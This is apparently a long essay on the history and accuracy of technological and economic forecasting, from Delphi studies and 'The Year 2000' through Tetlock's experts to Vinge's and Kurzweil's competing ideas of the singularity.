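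Gordon and Helmer acknowledged that perhaps a majority of the study's questions were ambiguous, and that they should have pressed dissenters harder for their reasons. They also answered the objection that publishing a forecast can make it come true or prevent it from doing so. Suppose an event has a 60 percent chance if nobody forecasts it, but publishing a probability x prompts preventive action that lowers the chance to 0.6 − 0.5x. A published forecast of 60 percent would be wrong, because the chance would drop to 30 percent, but a forecast of 40 percent would be correct, since 0.6 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.4. So a consistent forecast exists, though finding it requires knowing how people will react. Gordon and Helmer doubted that publishing their own results would affect history. Three years later, Helmer made the role of forecasts in shaping society the main subject of *Prospects of Technological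 Progress* (1967).

### "The Year 2000"

The most famous product of this movement was *The Year 2000* (1967), by Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener. Kahn had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND before co-founding the Hudson Institute in 1961. The book drew on five years of the institute's work and contains two different kinds of statement about the future.

The first is the "surprise-free" projection, which continues current trends, assuming no great crisis or turning point interrupts them. Kahn and Wiener did not claim that the projection would come true. They wrote that the most surprising outcome over thirty years might be "an absence of surprises". Among a thousand possible futures, the surprise-free one might have a probability well below one in a hundred and still be more likely than any of the other 999. They built "Standard Worlds" from such projections and varied them to produce alternatives.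 These scenarios were meant for thinking through policies, so a mismatch with the real year 2000 does not count as a failed forecast.

The second kind is much easier to score. The book lists one hundred technical innovations "very likely in the last third of the twentieth century", followed by 25 less likely ones and ten radical possibilities not expected by 2000, or perhaps ever. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the hundred. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of some technology forecasts from "The Year 2000"*, each judge independently rated every forecast from 1 (a remarkable prediction that had come true) to 5 (what were the forecasters thinking?), with 3 meaning "not yet". A forecast counted as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower.

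About 45 percent of the forecasts passed. The four best were about cheap worldwide communication, business use of computers, satellite broadcasts direct to homes, and the many uses of lasers. The four worst were about human hibernation for months or years, hibernation for hours or days, nuclear explosives for excavation and similar work, and cheap ground-based missile defence.

The judges disagreed widely about how many forecasts had come true. They agreed most on plainly worded items such as the satellite broadcasts, and least on vague ones such as "new techniques for keeping physically fit". The 45 percent figure is therefore approximate, and a stricter panel would have produced a lower one.

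Albright's paper sorts the forecasts into nine fields, including health, materials, defence, and transport and infrastructure. About 80 percent of the forecasts in computers and communication were right, compared with less than about 50 percent in every other field. Albright attributes the difference to steady trends, already visible in 1967, towards more capable and cheaper electronics. Cheaper components also let more people experiment, which helped sustain the trends.

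The economist John Kay reached a similar view of the Hudson Institute's work in *the future is not what it used to be* (Kay, 1998). He argued that anyone who had projected the historical pace of change forward from 1966 would have expected far more than occurred in materials, transport, drugs and ways of living, and too little only in electronics. That is compatible with a hit rate of 80 percent, because a forecaster can be right that businesses will use computers everywhere and still underestimate how powerful the computers will be. Kay also noticed failures unrelated to technical difficulty, such as automated grocery stores, which he wrote were feasible, "but we don't want them".

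Whether 45 percent is a poor result depends on how confident the forecasters were. Kahn and Wiener wrote that, for each item, one could find a responsible person to argue that it was very likely by 2000, and that they themselves "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent of these estimates". Muehlhauser rejects the more charitable reading that they only gave most items a probability between 65 and 90 percent, because the book describes the 25 less likely innovations as even-money bets, "give or take a factor of five". The top of that range, odds of five to one, is a probability of 83 percent, so the hundred likelier items should all have been above that.

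If Kahn and Wiener had given 90 percent to each of the hundred innovations, their Brier score would be 0.45, far worse than the 0.25 from answering 50 percent every time. Even at 65 percent each, the low end of the charitable reading, it would be 0.29. They were overconfident on any of these readings. Their skill is harder to judge because nobody in 1967 asked other experts about the same innovations, so there is no baseline. Forecasting human hibernation was also bolder than forecasting more business computers, but both count equally in the hit rate.

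### Popper's argument

One of RAND's own respondents thought the whole enterprise was hopeless. This person predicted that behavioural scientists would soon realise that nobody can forecast the future successfully, because it depends on "discoveries as yet unmade and inventions as yet uninvented". The philosopher Karl Popper had already published that argument in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). By "historicism" he meant the belief that social science can discover the course history will take, and he counted Marxism as an example. Mises Wire sets out the argument in three steps:

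1. The growth of human knowledge influences the course of history.
2. Nobody can predict the future growth of knowledge by rational methods.
3. Therefore nobody can predict the future course of history.

Popper's argument depends mostly on its second step, that no one can predict the future growth of scientific knowledge. He reasoned that someone who could work out today exactly what scientists will discover in thirty years would have made the discovery today. The same applies to a calculating machine or a whole society of scientists, because working out their future results amounts to producing them early.

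This argument is convincing for the content of a discovery, since anyone who states and justifies an unproved theorem has thereby proved it. But the conclusion in step 3 is broader than the premises support, because knowledge influences some parts of history much more than others. For example, everyone who would be over 40 in 2000 had been born by 1960, so forecasting their number required only assumptions about deaths. Popper accepted this kind of limit. *Can we predict the future course of history?* reproduces a passage from his preface in which he wrote that he had refuted only the prediction of developments so far as they "may be influenced by the growth of our knowledge". He did not object to economists testing a theory by predicting what will happen under stated conditions.

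Rates and totals are a harder case, because new knowledge does affect them. The best reply to Popper is that a total can be predictable even when its parts are not. An insurer can estimate how many of its customers will die next year without knowing which ones. In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore forecast that the number of components on a chip would double every year for ten years, and he did not need to know which inventions would make this possible. Statisticians have since forecast the costs of many technologies in the same way. Kahn and Wiener also thought that broad long-term trends were much easier to project than "complex sequences of unique events", and their success with computers supports this view. A forecaster can also avoid Popper's problem by predicting how people will use something they already have. Lasers, communications satellites and business computers all existed in 1967,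 which helps explain why the four best forecasts did well.

Popper still has a strong answer, which is that a trend, unlike a law, lasts only as long as the conditions behind it. The insurer's estimate works because many deaths are roughly independent and their causes change slowly, whereas a single discovery can alter a whole trend. RAND's population panel faced this problem because the population total depended on both when cheap contraceptives would become available and how many people would accept them. The panel agreed fairly well on the first but much less on the second. Moore's forecast depended on suitable inventions continuing to appear. They did, but he could not have derived that from anything known in 1965.

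The argument therefore allows forecasts of rates and totals, provided that they are conditional on the trend continuing and that forecasters give honest probabilities. It rules out certainty about those forecasts and detailed advance knowledge of discoveries. Logic alone cannot settle how far ahead a conditional forecast remains useful, so forecasts have to be scored against what happened. Forecasts can also fail for reasons other than ignorance of future discoveries. The forecast of nuclear excavation in *The Year 2000* failed mainly because of fallout, cost and public opposition. The basic technique already existed, since the United States was testing nuclear explosives for excavation when the book came out.

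Popper's limit also applies at any date. People in 1850 could not describe the discoveries of 1900, and people in 1957 could not describe those of 2000. If "singularity" meant only that nobody can foresee what future knowledge will bring, every period of scientific progress would qualify. Anyone who defines the singularity as a loss of predictability therefore has to say what gets worse at the turning point, for example that the prediction horizon shrinks from decades to months.

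## 1970 to 2005: old forecasts are scored and confidence falls

Popper had warned that a trend lasts only as long as the conditions behind it, and his warning came true for energy in the 1970s. Most forecasters had assumed that energy use would keep growing with the economy, as it had since the Second World War. In October 1973 Arab oil producers began an embargo against the United States, and the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. A second oil shock followed in 1979.

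Craig, Gadgil and Koomey (2002), in *What Can History Teach Us*, compared dozens of forecasts from the 1970s with actual US energy use in 2000, which was 105 exajoules, at the very bottom of the forecast range. Almost all the forecasters had thought so low a figure implausible, though the energy analyst Amory Lovins was an exception. The others had not foreseen how much more efficiently people and companies would use energy after the oil shocks, and they had been too sure of their figures.

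Some of the forecasts were meant to promote a product or a policy. Craig and colleagues write that the Atomic Energy Commission designed its 1962 forecast of electricity demand to sell nuclear power plants. President Nixon's Project Independence, announced within a month of the 1973 oil embargo, came with a graph showing the country becoming self-sufficient in oil by 1980. The graph had little or no analysis behind it, and oil imports were higher in 1980 than in 1973.

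Economic forecasters had trouble over much shorter periods. In the summer of 1978 there was much talk of a mild American recession by the end of the year, and the main forecasting services predicted fourth-quarter growth of about 2.6 percent, but the economy grew at 5.6 percent. Makridakis (1981), in *Forecasting accuracy and the assumption of constancy*, argued that statistical forecasting relies on patterns in the data staying the same, and that forecasters tended to forget this or leave it unsaid, which raised expectations they could not meet.

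Meanwhile, researchers had started checking older forecasts systematically. In *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, Wise (1976) compared Americans' predictions from those fifty years with what happened, and found that fewer than half had come true or were coming true. Specialists predicted developments in their own fields no better than other people did. Predictions about the effects of a technology were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself.

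### Sackman against Delphi

The harshest attack on the Delphi method came from inside RAND. Sackman (1974), in *Delphi Assessment*, examined about 150 Delphi studies and recommended that governments and companies stop using the method until someone had validated it experimentally.

One of Sackman's main charges was that expertise made little difference. He had asked his graduate students to rank the events in Gordon and Helmer's 1964 study. The typical student's ranking had a correlation of about 0.70 with the experts', where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. Sackman admitted that this was an informal classroom exercise and that the students had six more years of history to go on. The exercise also shows only that students and experts had similar opinions, and both groups could have been right. A 1950 experiment is better evidence because it measured accuracy. The better-informed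 half of 26 people got 56 percent of short-term predictions right and the less-informed half got 50 percent, a gap that chance could explain.

He also thought the answers were snap judgements. As a panellist in a Bell Canada study, he timed himself and finished 207 questions in 65 minutes, or 19 seconds each. He told the study's director that he had no confidence in the results.

Feedback between rounds could then pull such weakly held opinions together around a wrong number. Sackman cited a 1938 study in which the psychologist Douglas McGregor asked people to predict the next year's membership of the American Communist Party. When they had no information, the middle half of their answers ran from 100,000 to 1 million. McGregor then gave the same people past figures that he had secretly multiplied by five, and 76 percent of them predicted between 150,000 and 200,000. Another group, which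 saw the correct figures, agreed only slightly more, with 83 percent predicting between 30,000 and 40,000.

Sackman's most sweeping claim was that most Delphi questions were too vague for anyone to measure the accuracy of the forecasts. He wrote that a respondent asked when "mass information utilities" would become common could defend any answer from the spread of printed books to the next century. That criticism is fair for many items, but RAND's panels also gave dates for fusion power and global satellite communications, which can be checked. For the vague items, Sackman could show that Delphi was unvalidated but not that it was inaccurate, and he conceded that he had suggested, not proved, that most results were unreliable. The short-term forecasts he was able to check had a poor record. In one early Delphi exercise, seven panellists went through four rounds on the 1952 presidential election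 and converged on Adlai Stevenson, who lost.

*The Delphi Technique and Educational Planning* (OBrien, 1978) reports that Helmer, who defended Delphi, called Sackman's report a "singularly vituperative attack" that rested almost wholly on misconception, and that *Technological Forecasting and Social Change* gave an entire issue to defenders' replies. Helmer also granted that Delphi was open to many justified criticisms and needed much more research. OBrien reviewed the studies and found only one, an experiment on health planning, in which experts clearly outperformed others. He concluded that Delphi's validity was still unestablished after 25 years.

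A better defence of Delphi is that researchers seldom tested it as its inventors had described it. Rowe (2001) points out that laboratory studies often cut it down to one or two repeat rounds and ask for a single number, leaving out the written reasons for unusual answers. If Delphi's benefit comes from those reasons, the experiments could have missed it. But this defence only explains why good evidence for Delphi was missing.

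### Ascher and assumption drag

After Sackman criticised one method, the political scientist William Ascher asked whether the choice of method mattered much. In *Forecasting* (1978), he reviewed fifty years of expert forecasts of national trends in population, the economy, energy, transport and technology.

Error generally grew with the distance to the target date, so a recent forecast was usually a better guide than an old one. Ascher traced most of the large errors to core assumptions, his term for the forecaster's basic beliefs about the conditions in which a trend develops, for example that families will stay small or that fuel will stay cheap. The choice of method mattered less than getting these assumptions right. A sophisticated model could not correct a wrong assumption, since it only worked out the consequences of the mistake in more detail.

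He called forecasters' habit of keeping outdated core assumptions "assumption drag". American population forecasters, for instance, kept assuming the low birth rates of the 1930s after the baby boom had begun. The habit is partly excusable, because a few years of new data rarely show whether a change will last.

A simple calculation shows why an outdated assumption does most damage over long distances. American electricity use had been growing at about 7 percent a year before 1973, and afterwards growth dropped to a few percent. Suppose that a forecaster assumes 7 percent and the true rate turns out to be 2 percent, with use starting at 1:

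| Years ahead | Forecast | Actual | Forecast too high by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.07 | 1.02 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.40 | 1.10 | 27% |
| 10 | 1.97 | 1.22 | 61% |
| 25 | 5.43 | 1.64 | 231% |

The forecast looks respectable after one year, which makes long-range methods hard to test early. Ascher (2005), in *Forecasting for Environmental Decision Making*, later found problems with each of the usual shortcuts for testing them. Good short-term results don't show how well a model will predict later changes. A model may reproduce the past because its builders chose the numbers to fit it. Several models may agree simply because they share a core assumption. A model that fails one of these tests should probably be dropped, but passing them doesn't make it reliable.

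### Schnaars and the market forecasts

The marketing professor Steven Schnaars brought this kind of checking to business in his 1989 book *Megamistakes*. He surveyed dozens of sources, including *The Year 2000*, company studies, and magazines such as Business Week. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Flawed Forecasts*, he found that only about 20 percent of the technological forecasts were accurate and most of the others missed by a wide margin.

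Steven Schnaars's *Megamistakes* (1989) criticized a 1966 study by the aerospace company TRW, which had consulted 27 leading scientists. The study predicted a nuclear power plant on the Moon in 1980, vertical take-off aircraft as common as luxury cars by 1977, and robot soldiers doing most of the fighting by 1990. Schnaars thought that forecasters were captivated by the technology and had not asked who would buy it, or at what price.

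The picture telephone was his best case for that diagnosis. According to extracts in *Quote dump for Megamistakes*, the Institute for the Future, which Helmer and Gordon had helped to found, told AT&T in 1969 that Americans would be using 3 million picture telephones by 1985. The device worked, but customers saw little reason to pay so much more to see the person they were calling. The fax machine did eventually catch on, but more slowly than forecast. In 1968 one executive expected sales to reach 500,000 within a few years. Sales were still below 300,000 in 1987, after the market had taken off.

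Both products count as failures in a study published in 1989, yet millions of people now make video calls. The forecasters had the event roughly right but the date wrong by decades. That error is ruinous for a company about to build a factory, but it matters less to someone who wants to know what the next century will be like. The 20 percent figure also partly depends on when Schnaars was writing, since the forecasts in *The Year 2000* still had eleven years to run. Albright's judges later accepted about 45 percent of them. The business press prints forecasts because they are striking, so the ones it collected were probably less accurate than what forecasters believed on average.

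Schnaars made one large exception for computers, where even boastful forecasts had come true. He attributed this to steady progress in one direction, as Albright later did. He also found that short-range forecasts did much better. *The Accuracy of Business Week's Industry Outlook Survey* (Schnaars and Mohr, 1988) reports that 80 percent of the magazine's one-year outlooks got an industry's general direction right, and that its specific forecasts beat a naive baseline in all five industries examined.

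### From prediction to scenarios

Schnaars advised companies to use scenarios, and by then many already did. The usual example is the oil company Royal Dutch/Shell. In the early 1970s a planning group under Pierre Wack, who drew on Herman Kahn's methods, gave Shell's managers several accounts of the future oil market. The important one started from the interests of the oil-producing countries. Some of these countries already earned more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to keep increasing output at low prices, and a sharp price rise was likely that decade. Wack wanted to change how managers saw their situation, and he separated what was already bound to happen from what was still open. When the price jumped in 1973, Shell's managers had at least thought about what they would do. It is hard to know how much this helped, because most of the evidence comes from Shell's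 own planners and a single success could be luck.

Official statisticians made a similar shift. *New economic projections through 1990* (Kutscher, 1981) presented the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' outlook as three scenarios with different assumptions.

*The Limits to Growth* (1972) is the best-known study of the period to be misread as a forecast. Donella Meadows and her colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology wrote it for the Club of Rome, an international group of scientists and business people. They built a computer model of population, industry, food, pollution and resources, and ran it under different assumptions. In the standard run, with no major change in how people behaved, population and industry grew and then collapsed before 2100. In other runs, early limits on growth prevented the collapse. They presented the results as indications of how the system tended to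 behave, not as exact predictions.

Critics nevertheless accused it of predicting that oil would run out by 1992. That date comes from a table in the book. Known oil reserves would last 31 years at the current rate of use, but use was growing at 3.9 percent a year. If reserves would last s years at constant use, and use grows at a rate r, they last

ln(1 + rs) / r years,

where ln is the natural logarithm. With r = 0.039 and s = 31, the result is 20 years. The table also gave the answer for reserves five times as large, which is 50 years. The calculation's lesson was that exponential growth uses up even a huge discovery surprisingly fast, and the 20 years held only if nobody found more oil and use kept growing.

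The results are open to criticism even if they are called conditional. Ascher notes that the early Club of Rome models allowed for no response to rising pollution or shrinking resources, and that critics attacked them for leaving out technological progress. If people are certain to respond, a run that assumes they won't is of little use for predicting the actual future, although it may show why they should respond.

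Scenarios can't be scored for accuracy the way forecasts can. If planners describe futures with oil at $20, $50 and $100 a barrel, neither an actual price of $55 nor one of $150 would show whether they were right, because they never said how likely any price was. They could attach probabilities to price ranges and calculate a Brier score, but then they would be forecasting. Craig and colleagues accept the lack of a score and judge long-range energy forecasts by whether they help planners or influence the public. They add that a forecast may fail because people acted on it. That can happen, but the claim needs evidence that the forecast changed what people did, since otherwise any failed forecast could be called a success.

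### Tetlock's experts

Philip Tetlock asked experts for forecasts that he could score. From the 1980s onwards, he collected about 82,000 forecasts from 284 people who made their living by commenting or advising on politics and economics. He published the results in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005).

A typical question offered three outcomes, such as a governing party losing ground, holding its position or gaining, and the expert divided the probability among them. Tetlock scored the experts on calibration and on discrimination, which is the ability to give high probabilities to things that happen and low ones to things that don't. According to Collins, the experts in *Expert Political Judgment* barely did better than someone who gave each outcome a one-third probability. They beat a group of Berkeley undergraduates, but neither years of experience nor answering within their own specialty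 made a difference. Simple rules that continued the recent trend did better than the experts, and formal statistical models did better still.

The experts' performance did vary with their style of thinking. Borrowing from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, Tetlock called those who applied one big theory to everything "hedgehogs" and those who combined many smaller ideas and distrusted grand ones "foxes". Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, and they learned more from surprises. Tetlock used each expert's earlier answers to calculate how far an unexpected event should have moved that person's opinion. Foxes moved about 59 percent of that distance and hedgehogs 19 percent. If the evidence justified a drop from 70 to 40 percent, a typical fox would have gone to about 52 percent and a typical hedgehog to about 64.

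In one part of the study, Tetlock had experts work through detailed scenarios for the futures of Canada and Japan. Afterwards, the probabilities they gave to the alternatives added up to more than 100 percent. Foxes were more prone to this than hedgehogs, apparently because they found it easier to believe many different stories.

Tetlock's results are much weaker evidence about forecasts over decades than their reputation suggests. He asked for forecasts up to 25 years ahead, but Open Philanthropy reports that only a few of the 10-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due by 2005. The "long-term" forecasts in his book mostly looked three to five years ahead. Their accuracy was closer to chance than that of the one- and two-year forecasts, but the drop was smaller than Muehlhauser, who wrote the Open Philanthropy review, had assumed from hearing it described. The questions were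 also hard. For example, forecasting who will control parliament in a stable democracy two elections ahead is much harder than forecasting the number of pensioners, because control changes hands regularly.

By 2005 there was good evidence that political and economic experts add little to simple rules when forecasting a few years ahead. There was also fairly good, though rougher, evidence that published technology forecasts had been overconfident. Many people had come to believe the stronger claim that nobody can forecast anything useful decades ahead. A favourite story used to support it, retold in City A.M.'s *Prophets and loss*, was about a contest that The Economist began in 1984. Sixteen people made ten-year economic forecasts, and four London dustmen tied for first place with four company chairmen, ahead of four former finance ministers. With four people in each group, the ranking could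 easily have come out differently. Nobody had yet scored a large and varied set of forecasts with stated probabilities against a baseline over ten years or more.

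## 1983 to 2005: Vinge's unpredictable singularity and Kurzweil's predictable one

The researchers who scored old forecasts found that accuracy declined gradually as forecasts extended further into the future. Vernor Vinge, the mathematician and novelist whose 1993 essay people were still debating in 2026, thought instead that forecasting would fail abruptly at one event, the arrival of minds better than ours. He thought this was probably only decades away.

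Vinge first used the phrase "technological singularity" on a panel in 1982 and put the idea in print in *Omni* magazine in January 1983. The Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry reprints the passage. He wrote that once people create intelligences greater than their own, "the world will pass far beyond our understanding", and he compared the transition to the centre of a black hole. He concluded that a novelist setting a story more than a century ahead needed a nuclear war in between to keep the world intelligible.

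Ten years later he gave the idea its best-known form in a paper for a symposium that NASA sponsored. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, listed four routes to greater-than-human intelligence:

- Someone builds a computer that is "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- A large computer network, together with its users, wakes up as a single superhuman mind.
- The link between people and computers becomes so close that the users themselves count as superhuman.
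- Biologists find ways to improve the human brain.

Only the first of these is artificial intelligence in the usual sense, so the definition is broader than Riemer and Peter's summary, which covers only machines. Vinge thought it very likely that improving people would be easier than building a mind from nothing, because human brains have already solved the hardest problems.

The first three routes depend largely on better hardware. Hardware had improved steadily for decades, and Vinge expected superhuman intelligence within thirty years mainly because of that trend. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years, so Vinge gave dates, saying he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. That is better than most forecasts of the period, but he didn't give a probability. The essay's abstract also sets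 an earlier deadline of 2023, thirty years from 1993, for having "the technological means" to create such a mind, so the forecast could be right about one deadline and wrong about the other.

Vinge argued by analogy that progress would then speed up. Natural selection tests an adaptation by whether the animals that have it survive. People can simulate the possibilities in their heads, and they solve many problems thousands of times faster than natural selection does. A mind that ran such simulations much faster should bring a comparable jump. The analogy makes a speed-up plausible but gives no rate. The economist Robin Hanson replied in 1998 that computers had been making engineers "smarter" for decades without accelerating Moore's law, because the design problems had become harder at the same time.

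### Why prediction should fail

Vinge's plainest explanation of why he expected unpredictability comes from a 2001 interview quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction. After the singularity, he said, "the creative impetus would not be from us", so the results would be in some sense unknowable. People cannot work out in advance what a mind better than their own will think of.

Vinge's argument is close to Popper's argument about future discoveries, but Popper's limit applies at any date, whereas Vinge explains why forecasting gets harder after the singularity. Forecasters can never describe future inventions, but until the singularity they can at least assume that people much like themselves will make them, for familiar reasons and at a familiar pace.

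In 1998, Hanson invited 34 people to debate Vinge's idea. Thirteen wrote comments, and Vinge answered them (Hanson 1998, *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*). Vinge was used to audiences who doubted that machines could ever match people, but these critics mostly accepted that superhuman minds were possible and objected to the word "unknowable".

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *comments on Vinge's Singularity* (1998), thought it unfortunate that some people had made unpredictability part of the definition. Taken strictly, the claim is that knowledge of the later world cannot be had at all. If that were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the singularity go well, since no present action would have foreseeable results. Bostrom offered some things that he thought people could predict:

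- A superintelligence would start colonising space in all directions, at a substantial fraction of the speed of light.
- If several independent agents were competing, economics would predict some of their behaviour.
- A superintelligence would have great power to make the world fit its values. Those values would be its creators', unless someone made a serious mistake. So a forecaster who knew what the creators valued would know roughly where the world was heading.

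Nobody can check any of these forecasts soon, and the third depends on builders succeeding in giving a machine the values they intend. But Bostrom only needed the predictions to be better than guesses to show that the future beyond the singularity is partly predictable. He also made a distinction that Vinge's language blurs. We may be unable to imagine what it is like to be a superhuman mind, much as a goldfish can't imagine being a person, and still be able to predict a good deal of what such a mind will do.

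Hanson disputed the goldfish comparison. He argued that goldfish fail to understand us because they seem incapable of abstract thought, whereas people have general language and sciences of mind. Superhuman minds therefore need not baffle us as much as we baffle goldfish. He saw "a fog of possibilities, as usual" in the future rather than a wall across it.

In *Unpredictability of AI*, Yampolskiy (2019) defended a narrower version of Vinge's claim with a short proof. If a person could accurately predict every decision of a superintelligence, that person could make the same decisions and would be as smart as the superintelligence. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so nobody can accurately predict all of its decisions.

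The proof rules out someone who can predict every decision, but it leaves open that someone could predict most of them. It also leaves open that someone could work out in a month what the machine decides in a second, since that person would hardly be the machine's equal. Yampolskiy also accepts that people can often predict where a system will end up without knowing how it will get there. For example, the developers of the chess computer Deep Blue didn't know which moves it would choose, but they knew it would try to win, and in 1997 it beat the world champion.

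A very capable system's outcome can be easier to forecast than its steps, but this helps only if people know its goal. The rules of chess define winning, but Yampolskiy notes that people may know a real system's goal only in abstract terms, such as "make the world better". Bostrom's third prediction has the same weakness. The predictability of the later world therefore depends more on how well builders understand their machines than on how clever the machines are.

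In his replies to the critics, Vinge reduced his position to two claims: that superhuman intelligence was plausible within a few more years of technical progress, and that it would bring progress "qualitatively less understandable" than before. He said that he had no decisive argument against Hanson, though his intuition still favoured the strong version. In a message quoted in *Re: Singularity: Vinge responds* (Lorrey, 1998), Hanson concluded that Vinge seemed to mean only that "big changes will come when we get superhumans". Hanson's complaint is fair. The milder claim is much easier to believe than the strong version, but Vinge never said how to measure understandability, or how much of it we would have to lose.

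### What Vinge expected to see if he was wrong

Vinge was unusually willing to describe how his prediction could fail. In his 1993 essay, he gave one sign to watch for, which was hardware improvement beginning to level off in the early 2000s. This would happen if the brain turned out to be far more powerful than most researchers thought, because nobody would be able to automate the design work. Vinge (2005), in *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005, September 2005*, suggested that a form of Murphy's law might defeat Moore's law: the maximum effectiveness of software grows only with the logarithm of the hardware's power.

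Suppose that effectiveness is simply the base-10 logarithm of hardware power. A thousandfold improvement then always adds 3. Going from a thousand to a million doubles effectiveness, from 3 to 6. The next thousandfold improvement raises it by only half, from 6 to 9, and the one after that by a third. Exponential progress in chips would produce merely linear progress in what the chips could do. (Vinge admitted that he had not defined "effectiveness", and he offered the rule as a scenario, not a finding.)

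The symptoms would be large software projects failing, weak demand for faster hardware, and software too poor to help design the next generation of chips. Vinge (2007), in *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen*, called the resulting period the "Age of Failed Dreams" and pictured elderly nerds in 2040 asking where the singularity was. He still considered the singularity the most likely outcome barring catastrophe, but "not at all a sure thing".

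Some software projects would fail in any case, so Vinge proposed a better test in 1998. If programmers kept engineering their largest systems step by step, he would bet on failure. If they turned to non-deterministic methods more like biology, the singularity was probably coming. His forecast has done well on this test. The leading AI systems of the 2020s are neural networks that developers train on data rather than program line by line, and demand for the chips that run them has soared. The evidence on his 1993 sign is more mixed. Processor clock speeds stalled in the mid-2000s, but manufacturers kept total computing power growing by running more processors in parallel.

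These signs bear on whether superhuman intelligence will arrive, but they aren't evidence that the world after it will be unknowable. Vinge's 2005 talk also weakens the image of a wall, because it allowed for two kinds of transition. A "hard takeoff" might take less than 100 hours, with no obvious warning. A "soft takeoff" would take years, and people might disagree about when it had begun and ended. Forecasters could keep revising their forecasts during a soft takeoff, and the prediction horizon might shrink gradually without ever vanishing.

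### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

The inventor Ray Kurzweil used the same word for something he thought he could plot on a graph. His main claim, which he called the law of accelerating returns, appeared in his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, and he developed it in a 2001 essay and in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005).

The law starts from the S-shaped curve that any single technology follows as it nears its limits. Kurzweil added that a new technology then takes over and begins its own S-curve from a higher level, so the successive curves together look like one long exponential. Computing went from electromechanical machines to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law describes only the last of these, but the computing power a dollar could buy rose through all five.

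He also offered a mechanism, in which better computers help people design better computers. In his simplest model, computing power V is proportional to knowledge W about how to build computers, and knowledge grows in proportion to computing power:

V = aW, and W′ = bV,

where a and b are constants and W′ is the growth of knowledge per year. Together these give W′ = abW, which is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then let spending on computers grow exponentially as well. The growth rate itself now rises, and he called the result double exponential growth. It is much faster, but still finite at every date. Neither version of the model contains a finite-time singularity.

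The trend has held up well for computing. In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil calculated that an inflation-adjusted dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had when the 2005 book came out. That is 13.5 doublings in about 18 years, or one every 16 months.

The law covers much more than this, because Kurzweil extended it from chips to the whole of evolution. Life took billions of years to produce animals with brains, humans appeared far more quickly, and technology has moved faster still. In the 2001 essay he wrote that the 21st century would bring about 20,000 years of progress at the current rate. The figure follows if the rate of progress doubles every decade and each decade counts at its final rate. Ten years at twice the current rate, ten at four times, and so on up to 1,024 times, add up to 20,460 years. If the rate rises continuously instead, the total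 is about 15,000. A bigger problem than the arithmetic is that nobody has defined a year's worth of progress.

Kurzweil expected a computer to pass a demanding Turing test by 2029, conversing in text so well that judges could not tell it from a person. He put the singularity at 2045. By his calculation, the machine intelligence created that year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. The 2024 book keeps both dates and describes the singularity as people merging with AI, connecting their brains to computers in the cloud to extend their minds "many millions-fold".

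This is a forecast about people as well as machines, and it conflicts with two of the other definitions. Kurzweil says the word captures our present inability to comprehend such radical change, but adds that people will improve their own minds quickly enough to adapt. A singularity in his sense could therefore happen without change ever outpacing people's ability to adapt. He also concedes that nobody can say with confidence what life will be like afterwards, but he has always claimed to know when the singularity will come and roughly how.

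### The missing point on the curve

An exponential curve has no special point. The technology writer Kevin Kelly raised this objection to the singularity before Princeton CITP's Ed Felten did, arguing in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) that the explosion is an illusion of the graph. On an ordinary scale, exponential growth seems to shoot upwards at the right-hand edge. If the graph is extended by ten years, the stretch that looked vertical now looks flat, and a new vertical stretch appears at the new edge. The singularity would therefore have looked near to anyone who drew the graph, at any time in history.

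Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, accepted the mathematics and agreed that the singularity "is not a discrete event", but argued that the effect of growth changes along the curve. When the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet, grew from 10,000 nodes to 20,000, only a few thousand scientists cared. When the network later grew from 10 million to 20 million, the curve looked identical but the consequences were far greater.

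That is a good answer, but if the special point lies in the consequences, someone has to choose a threshold, and the date depends on that choice. Suppose that computing per dollar doubles every 16 months and nothing else matters. A threshold a thousand times lower than Kurzweil's then comes ten doublings earlier, in about 2032. Kurzweil has not always kept to this answer. In 2024 he wrote that we had entered "the sharply steepening part of the exponential curve" in the early 2020s, but an exponential has no such part, and where it seems to bend depends on the graph's vertical scale.

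Felten's and Kelly's objections don't apply to Vinge's singularity. Michael Morehouse, a commenter under Felten's post, noted that Vinge and Good do not seem to have included exponential growth in their definitions. In early 2026 a reader made a similar point to Kelly, saying that the real question was whether the rules change, as they do when water freezes, and that this can't be determined from a smooth curve. Kelly agreed, admitted that he had mixed up the two ideas, and added that a change of that kind could come "any day now".

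A subtler problem is the choice of curve. Alexander Chislenko, one of the 1998 commentators, remarked that people pay most attention to whatever is just about to peak. They had watched population until its growth slowed, then energy use until that slowed, then the expansion into space, and most recently computing. Vinge accepted the general point but thought computing was different because it is plausibly connected with creating superhuman minds.

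Kurzweil made that connection by estimating that 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁶ calculations per second would be enough to reproduce what a human brain does. In 2006 he expected researchers to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years, which would supply the software. They have not done so, and machines instead learned language by training on enormous amounts of text, with little help from brain scanning. Kurzweil had presented the brain as proof that the software could exist, not as its only source, so the missed forecast weakens his account of how AI would arrive more than it weakens his date.

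### The countdown chart

Kurzweil's evidence for the larger law was a set of charts called "Countdown to Singularity". They plot major events in the history of life and technology, with the time before the present on one axis and the time until the next event on the other. Both axes are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line.

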